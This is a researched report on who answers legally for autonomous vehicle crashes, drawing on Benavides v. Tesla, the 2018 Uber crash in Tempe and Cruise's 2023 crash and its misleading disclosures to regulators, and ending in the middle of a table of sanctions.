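# Fleet operators as the accountable party for autonomous systems: robotaxis and AI agent platforms

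## Who could answer for a car without a driver

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers order it through an app and ride with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving without human control or monitoring, at least within set conditions. By September 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. Autonomous vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to the federal road safety agency in the previous twelve months, according to the same paper. Since federal reporting began in 2021, the companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of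 them serious, and two deaths. These counts include crashes that other road users caused, so they do not measure fault.

When a human driver hits someone, the police, insurers and courts start with the driver. A robotaxi has no driver, and several companies may have been involved in the trip. One of them has to be the accountable principal, the party that answers for what the autonomous system does, much as a principal in agency law answers for its agent. The leading candidate is the fleet operator, the company that runs the cars as a service, decides where, when and how many of them run, and supplies the people who support them. Similarly, many companies now run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for their customers, often using a model that another company built, so more than one company might have to answer for an agent that harms a customer.

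### The parties to one trip

Up to eight parties can stand around a single ride.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The destination, and usually a button to ask for help or a stop | What a person in the back seat saw and felt |
| Fleet operator | Service area, hours, number of cars, upkeep, support staff | Trip records, video, calls with remote staff, earlier incidents across the fleet |
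| ADS maker | The driving software, its updates and its limits | Sensor logs, and the best available account of why the software acted as it did |
| Carmaker | Brakes, steering, body | Data from the vehicle's own recorders |
| Vehicle owner | Whether to put the car into service, sometimes its upkeep | Little, unless it also runs the car |
| Ride-hailing platform | Which trips go to the car, the fare, often customer support | The booking, the route, the passenger's complaint |
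| Remote staff | Advice to the car, or in some services the driving itself | What their screens showed them at the time |
| Insurer | The price and terms of cover | What the policyholder hands over |

A remote assistant gives the ADS information, advice or a new goal but does not drive, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time.

So far, one company has usually filled several of these roles. In 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, a draft order on the state's robotaxi rules, described every permit holder as a company that makes, owns and operates its own fleet. The commission expected this to change. Uber was already sending passengers to Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, and the commission had no specific rules for a platform that dispatches another company's robotaxis. It asked whether such a platform should have to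 report trip data, and what should happen in an emergency if passengers rely on the platform's customer support and never reach the operator. It also asked about privately owned cars that might one day earn fares on a ride-hailing platform, which would make the owner separate from all the other parties in the table.

The right-hand column matters to anyone hurt in a crash because the companies with the most to lose from the crash hold the fullest record of it, and a pedestrian's lawyer or a police officer has to ask them for it.

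### Why the passenger is not the driver

Engineers and regulators classify automated cars on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 car needs no one ready to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it. A Level 5 car would need no one ready to take over anywhere.

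Robotaxis without a human driver operate at Level 4. If something fails, the automated driving system (ADS) must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without relying on the passenger to step in. Someone in the back seat has no duty to watch the road and no way to act on what they see. Passengers can't hurt anyone by driving badly, though they can in other ways, such as opening a door into a cyclist.

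### Three ways of answering

A company can answer for a crash in civil court, before a regulator or in a criminal court, and the outcome in one does not settle the others.

An injured person can seek damages in civil court by three main routes. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. For example, an operator might keep its cars running in thick fog although it knows that their sensors work poorly in fog. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, as when a courier firm pays for injuries its driver caused by running a red light on a delivery. Product liability falls on the maker of a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. A software maker might have to pay because its system failed to recognise a stopped lorry.

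Of these, vicarious liability fits a robotaxi least well, because it requires a wrongdoer, and in law software cannot be one. The doctrine would make the operator liable if a remote driver it employed steered into a cyclist. Calling the operator the accountable principal for the ADS in effect proposes that the law treat the software's driving the same way.

A regulator can fine a company or take away its permit, whether or not anyone was hurt. In October 2021, a test car of Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the state's vehicle department took away the company's permit. The department gave the permit back by late 2022, on the condition that a safety driver sit in the car.

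Criminal guilt means conviction for an offence on proof beyond reasonable doubt. A fleet manager who knowingly sent out a car with failing brakes could face a manslaughter charge if it killed somebody. Insurers will cover damages, but they generally will not cover fines and cannot cover a prison sentence.

### A contrast with a human at the wheel: Benavides v. Tesla

American juries have already divided blame between a driver and the maker of the software that was helping to drive. The best-known verdict came from a federal court in Miami in August 2025.

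On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a set of Level 2 features that steer the car and manage its speed. The system's limit on that road was 45 miles an hour, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing about 62 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

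Before trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) set out considerable evidence against both McGee and Tesla. McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He accepted that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at stop signs, and the parties agreed that a driver who did what Level 2 demands could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it did not warn him of them or apply its emergency brakes. Tesla's manual reserved Autopilot's steering function for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, yet the company let drivers turn it on along two-lane county roads like this one. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention.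 After a strikeout, he would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla had recorded the misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature.

WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary from a defence law firm, recounts that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two claims before trial, for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. The case went to the jury on Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes the two tests that Florida courts apply to a design. One is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and its absence left the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiffs named three things that the car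 lacked: geofencing to keep Autopilot from working on that road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that McGee alone caused it. Under Florida law, juries must indeed judge a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. Tesla and the Chamber also argued that makers will offer fewer safety features if they must pay whenever a reckless driver overrides one. That is a reasonable concern about the rule, but it does not address the 23 strikeouts.

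The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, according to *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, a report by Electrek, which is openly critical of the company. Tesla's share was $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's death. McGee had already settled. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

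Most of the dispute since then has been over the $200 million punitive award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Tesla argues that Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for a disregard of life "equivalent to manslaughter", a standard close to that of criminal law. If that argument fails, Tesla wants the court to apply a state cap of three times the compensatory damages it actually owes, which would cut the award to about $128 million. Judge Bloom upheld the full verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the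 attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending as of August 2026.

One verdict is not enough to support a general rule. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*. Other suits settle before they reach a jury, which leaves no finding about who was at fault. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September 2026.

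The Miami case also shows why it matters who holds the crash data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some data from the crash did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. In August 2025, Tesla called the plaintiffs' account of a cover-up false and pointed out that the court had so far found no bad faith. In October, Electrek reports, the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

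### The case for the fleet operator

Without a driver, it is not obvious who would bear the 67% of the fault assigned to McGee. Tesla could not use its main defence, that a reckless human caused the crash, if the only person in the car were a passenger.

The three features that the plaintiffs found missing suggest where the share might go. In a robotaxi service, the fleet operator sets the geofence, which is the service area. There is no driver to monitor, but people working for the operator or its contractor have to watch the cars. Of the three features, only the braking is clearly the ADS maker's responsibility.

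The operator also decides every day whether the cars go out, in what weather and on which streets. In April 2026, California's vehicle department gained the power to limit these decisions by cutting a fleet's size, area or hours, according to the California State Assembly paper. The department directs those orders at the "manufacturer", the state's term for the company that holds the permit, which so far has usually also been the fleet operator.

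The operator also has a record of every trip, so it can notice the same odd manoeuvre in forty cars before one of them hurts somebody. A bad software release endangers people around every car that runs it, not just one car as with a bad human driver, but the operator can call all of its cars in within the hour. Under Florida law, courts judge a product's design by what was known when the maker built it, but a negligence claim against an operator would depend on what the operator knew on the day of the trip.

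The operator can insure its whole fleet and build the premium into the fare. An injured pedestrian then has one company to claim against and does not have to work out first whether a sensor, a line of code or a brake pad failed. The operator can recover the money from its suppliers afterwards, under the terms of their contracts.

The main doubt about holding an operator accountable is that, if it did not write the software, it may be unable to inspect it and will almost certainly be unable to change it. In Pony.ai's 2021 crash, a tiny rounding discrepancy led a diagnostic check to report that the car was not where it should be. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code at once because the code was its own. A company that had leased the same system could have parked its cars but would have had to wait for somebody else to find the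 error.

There is still a case for holding a robotaxi operator accountable even if it cannot see how its cars make decisions. A courier firm cannot see how its drivers make decisions either, but the law has long made it pay for their lapses, on the grounds that it chose the drivers, profits from their work and can stop them from driving. A robotaxi operator can choose its supplier, insist on access to the logs and stop the cars. How useful those powers are depends on the terms it can negotiate. An operator with only one possible supplier and no right to the logs would be paying for faults it could neither foresee nor fix, while the company that could fix them would have less reason to do so quickly.

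## Tempe, 2018: the safety driver was convicted and the company was not charged

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Uber had written the driving software, ran the test cars and employed the people who sat in them, so it could not have argued that it had no control over a supplier's code. Other companies made the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, and the laser sensor on its roof. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

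### Why the car did not brake

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, the speed limit, on a lit road. Herzberg was crossing well away from any crosswalk, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood suggested that the drug had impaired her judgment. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than a lane away from the car's path.

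| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
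| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to expect that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

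The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no sound or light told the driver that it had begun. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

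The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre's trials with a crash dummy supported it. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and made the two systems work together.

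### The safety driver and her job

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down toward where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no activity at the time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

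Uber banned phones at the wheel, but it had also made the rule easier to break. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. Uber then had the driver do the logging on a simpler tablet, and said the change allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. With one employee in the car, nobody else was there to notice if the driver used a phone, and she now sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job.

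The camera facing the driver could have made up for some of this, but supervisors rarely looked at its footage. They usually checked it after someone reported a problem, and between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed three failings by Uber that contributed to the crash: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and too little action against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also faulted Arizona, which did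 not require companies testing with a person in the car to submit an application or safety plan, and still did not twenty months after Herzberg's death.

### What happened to Uber and to Vasquez

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state, and in May 2018 Uber closed the Tempe operation and laid Vasquez off. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019), so no civil jury divided the fault as the Miami jury did between McGee and Tesla. The family could not have used the NTSB's accident report in a suit for damages, because federal law bars such reports from evidence in those cases.

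In December 2018, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour and with two employees in each car. It later gave up developing its own self-driving cars and did not return to driverless testing until November 2026, using Nuro's software in Lucid's cars (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*).

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because it had once run a public safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County, as Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) explains. On March 4, 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote in a letter that her office had reviewed all the evidence and found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as quoted in Wamsley's *Uber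 Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. That wording does not specify which element of an offence she thought the state could not prove. She made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Polk wrote that the video probably gave a false picture of the collision, and that she recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez would or should have seen from the driver's seat.

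In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, LAist reported. The court could reduce her felony conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

### The moral crumple zone

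Two years before Herzberg's death, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish posted a paper about accidents in which blame settles on whoever was nearest to the machine. The published version, *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had only limited control over the technology. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. Airline pilots are especially exposed, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), because software flies the aircraft for most of the journey while the law holds the pilots responsible throughout.

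Vasquez had plenty of control, so she is a weaker example than she first appears of someone blamed for an outcome she had little control over. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, but she was watching television. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly, but on the NTSB's figures a driver who was looking at the road would have had a few seconds.

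The better argument for Vasquez is that her job was very hard to do well. She had driven the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode, and people are very poor at watching for rare failures, especially as the machine becomes more reliable. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the drivers' task was, according to Streetsblog USA. But complacency explains a lapse in attention better than it explains starting a television show before the trip and leaving it on. The NTSB also described one of her looks down, which lasted 26.5 seconds, as deliberate.

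Elish's idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez neglected a real duty, so convicting her for that was not scapegoating. But several other safeguards, all up to Uber, could probably have saved Herzberg: the Volvo's own brakes, software that kept track of where she had been, a second employee, or a supervisor who checked the footage. Uber also had good reason to expect a distracted driver, because it had already caught 18. After the crash, it installed a camera system that chimes and sends a report to a supervisor when a driver looks away for several seconds. That would probably do more to keep a safety driver's eyes on the road than the distant threat of prosecution.

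The idea also applies better to criminal blame than to blame in general. Uber was not charged, but it paid a settlement, closed its Arizona operation and drew severe criticism from the NTSB. A civil jury can divide fault between a person and a company, whereas a criminal court can convict both, either or neither but cannot assign each a share of the guilt. When the case against the person is simple and the case against the company is hard, the person may well be the only one convicted.

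### Why a case against Uber was hard to make

Because a company acts only through people, prosecutors who want to convict one of causing a death generally have to prove the offence through the conduct of particular people whose acts the law treats as the company's own. Criminal negligence also requires a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do, which is more than the carelessness needed for a civil claim.

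Different people at Uber had probably made the key decisions, each for an ordinary reason. Engineers delayed the braking to avoid false alarms and switched off Volvo's system because the radars interfered with each other. Managers reduced the staff to one employee per car so they could run more cars. Each choice relied on an attentive driver to catch whatever went wrong. The danger came from combining these choices, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove that any one person had seen the whole danger or had been grossly negligent in missing it.

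Uber had not clearly broken any rule. Arizona did not require a safety plan, and no federal standard required the emergency braking that Uber had switched off. Vasquez, by contrast, had broken her employer's phone policy, and Arizona law forbids watching television while driving. Her conduct also gave Uber a defence, because it had trained her and banned phones, and she would probably have prevented the crash if she had followed its instructions.

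### With nobody in the driver's seat

If the Tempe car had been empty, Uber would have lost its best defence, but prosecutors would still have had to prove gross negligence in decisions spread across several teams. A death caused by an empty car could therefore easily end without a conviction. Clear legal duties would help, because if a permit required working emergency brakes and an operator switched them off, prosecutors would at least have a definite breach to start from.

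No prosecutor appears to have charged a robotaxi company, or any of its remote staff, with causing a death or injury in a crash since then. Cruise settled a criminal case after a 2023 crash, but the case concerned what the company told regulators afterwards. Prosecutors still charge people at the wheel. In July 2026, a Texas man faced a manslaughter charge after his Tesla, with its driver assistance on, hit a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The federal road safety agency is also investigating the crash, according to Chen's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (2026). Some press accounts report an allegation that the man floored the accelerator, which would make his case more like McGee's in Florida than Vasquez's.

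In a robotaxi service, the nearest human may be in an office, looking at a screen. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that Tesla has already reported one crash to the federal agency as a "remote operator collision". If a remote driver hit somebody because the video lagged or a camera failed to show them, Elish's argument would apply more strongly than it did in Tempe, where Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking through the windscreen.

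## Cruise, 2023: a crash and what the company left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of an empty robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. It belonged to Cruise, which wrote the driving software, ran the fleet and held the permits. General Motors (GM) had bought a majority of Cruise in March 2016, in a deal that valued the three-year-old company at $1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). By 2023, GM owned about 79%. Unlike the car in the Tempe crash, the robotaxi had no safety driver to charge, so the authorities dealt with Cruise. Most of the penalties were for what Cruise had told them about the crash.

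### The fleet cut of August 2023

Cruise was already having problems that summer. On August 10, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, authorised it to expand its driverless taxi service. The California State Assembly paper recounts that within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars themselves, could only suspend or revoke a permit. It did not want to take Cruise off the road, so it got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

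That arrangement relied on Cruise's cooperation, and by October the company wanted to grow again. The crash happened on the evening of October 2, the day before the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet.

### The crash

Much of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's report and filed both reports with the utilities commission in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

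At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 miles an hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault.

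The Cruise car hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did and 0.78 seconds after she landed in its lane. Its software had tracked both her and the Nissan and predicted that their paths would cross, but it did not account for a collision between them when planning the car's route. The car began braking a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to brake by the moment she landed to miss her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. Braking slightly later than that might still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

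A human driver would probably have avoided what came next. The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after hitting a person head-on, but to pull over out of traffic after a less serious side collision. To tell which had happened, the software checked where it had last tracked the object it hit. The laser sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, sticking out to one side, so the software recorded a side collision and the car began to pull over.

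The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with the woman underneath. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to stop.

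The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but here it added to the danger. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona did not intervene until the car had come to its final stop.

### What Cruise knew, and when

People close to the crash saw signs of the dragging at once. A contractor who went to the scene found blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. According to notes from a later internal interview, a remote assistant said "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that either observation reached senior staff that night, and Cruise did not interview its remote assistants until more than a week later.

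More than 200 employees joined an online "war room" that night and the next day, and their discussion soon turned to the press. The fire department's statement had mentioned the robotaxi but not the Nissan, and early news reports blamed Cruise. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise had a 14-second clip showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. It gave the clip to the police, who in return let the company take its car away instead of impounding it. Staff made a slower version for journalists that ended just before the Cruise car hit her. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wanted to release only the four seconds showing the Nissan's impact. Employees said he wanted to avoid showing the woman's injuries.

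Shortly after midnight, press staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know this was false. At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that it had moved on with the woman beneath it. He posted this in the war room's chat channel, which then had 77 people in it. The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until 6:28 a.m.

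By then, more than 100 people were on a crisis call where participants discussed the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct the company's public statement, partly because they feared that editing it would hurt their credibility. Press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published it.

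Just after noon, engineers showed the leadership a detailed analysis of the car's movements and asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

### What each authority saw

Cruise spent October 3 briefing officials. It planned to play the full recording at each meeting and wait for questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself".

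| Time on October 3 | Audience | What Cruise showed or said | How the full account came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | Mayor's office | Full video over a poor connection; no mention of the dragging | An official apparently noticed the second movement but did not ask about dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | Video that kept cutting out; no mention of the dragging | Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
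| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed video; no mention of the dragging | Another agency told the DMV; Cruise supplied the video on October 13 |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Utilities commission | A phone call; no mention of the dragging | Cruise supplied the video on October 19 |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, without interruption | Officials saw the car move and asked about it |
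| All day | Press | A clip that ended before the Cruise car's impact, and the "complete stop" line | *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6 |

The plan failed with NHTSA because the engineer sharing his screen had a bad internet connection. He also paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. According to notes from a planning session that morning, a deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said the company would have to explain it. The team drafted an answer in case anyone asked. Nobody did, and someone later marked the question "[Not discussed]" in the team's notes.

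The DMV and Cruise still disagree about how much of the crash video Cruise showed the DMV. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise insisted it had shown the complete video several times, and that the Highway Patrol, which also attended the meeting, backed the DMV. One Cruise employee who attended shared the DMV's recollection, while several others remembered the full video playing, with interruptions. A forensic check of the engineer's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that this was "beside the point" because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging.

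The DMV then asked for footage from all nine cameras. On October 13 Cruise showed it a different compilation that used six cameras and left out the low front views that best showed the impact and the pull-over. A DMV official objected immediately, and Cruise uploaded the original that day.

The utilities commission got less information from Cruise than the other regulators did. The Cruise employee who phoned the commission's analyst says he offered to show her the video and she declined, but she swore in a declaration that he made no such offer. When Cruise answered the commission's written questions on October 19, it described the car pulling over but did not mention that the woman was under it, though the attached video showed this.

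The written reports to NHTSA later cost Cruise the most money. Under a standing order, companies must report certain crashes within a day and describe in writing what happened before, during and after the collision. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted Cruise's report and sent it to three colleagues for approval. One of them was the deputy general counsel, who had called the dragging the biggest issue that morning. The report Cruise filed at 2:37 p.m. omitted it. The same paralegal filed the ten-day report without anyone else's review, stating that there was nothing new. Cruise described the dragging to NHTSA in a recall report on November 2. It added the dragging to its crash report the next day, after GM pressed it to.

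### Carelessness or concealment

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed "poor leadership", mistakes in judgment, poor coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It did not find that anyone intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to city officials, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide what the video showed from the DMV.

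Cruise coordinated the briefings poorly, sending a different team to each of the four meetings. Some of the people giving the briefings first learned that the car had moved again while watching the video with the officials. The chief legal officer said he left the DMV meeting unaware of the dragging. Dan Luu, who published a detailed summary of the report, argues that Cruise's behaviour was normal for the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large companies, but that such behaviour is unacceptable in fields where failures can kill people.

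Still, some of the evidence is hard to explain as confusion. Employees recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet" because the officials had not noticed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel reasoned, fairly, that relief after the meeting does not prove anyone had planned to hide it. But by early afternoon Cruise's leaders had seen a full analysis of the dragging, and some of its staff knew that the video had failed in front of two regulators. Nobody called the regulators to correct this, though a phone call would have been enough. The company went further with the press, repeating a statement that senior communications staff knew was false.

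The investigation also had limits. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm's clients were both Cruise and GM, and that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's. That leaves a gap in the evidence about GM, Cruise's parent company, which had enough influence to get the crash report corrected.

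Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of Cruise's intent. In November 2024 they charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record, the one-day report, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The company had strong business reasons to settle, and no court tested what any employee intended. The evidence suggests that people at Cruise knew the worst fact about the crash and chose to leave it for the regulators to find. This seems to fall short of a coordinated cover-up, but a bad internet connection doesn't fully explain it.

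Unlike in Tempe, prosecutors charged the company. It is easier to hold a company responsible for a false report than for a death, because the company files the report in its own name and prosecutors can compare it with what its staff knew that day. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for making sure that the employees responsible no longer worked there. Quinn Emanuel wrote that senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have led the briefings, and it declined to put the main blame on the engineer with the faulty connection.

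### The sanctions

Three regulators and the Justice Department acted against Cruise.

| Date | Authority | Legal ground | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | For the commercial permit: vehicles unsafe for public operation, and misrepresentation of safety information (state regulations, title 13, section 228.20(b)(6) and (b)(3)). For the driverless testing permit: an act or omission that made testing an unreasonable risk, and a need for immediate suspension (section 227.42(b)(5) and (c)) | Suspension of both permits, with no end date; no fine |
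| Order of December 1, 2023, settled in 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Alleged failure to provide complete information, and misleading public comments | $112,500 |
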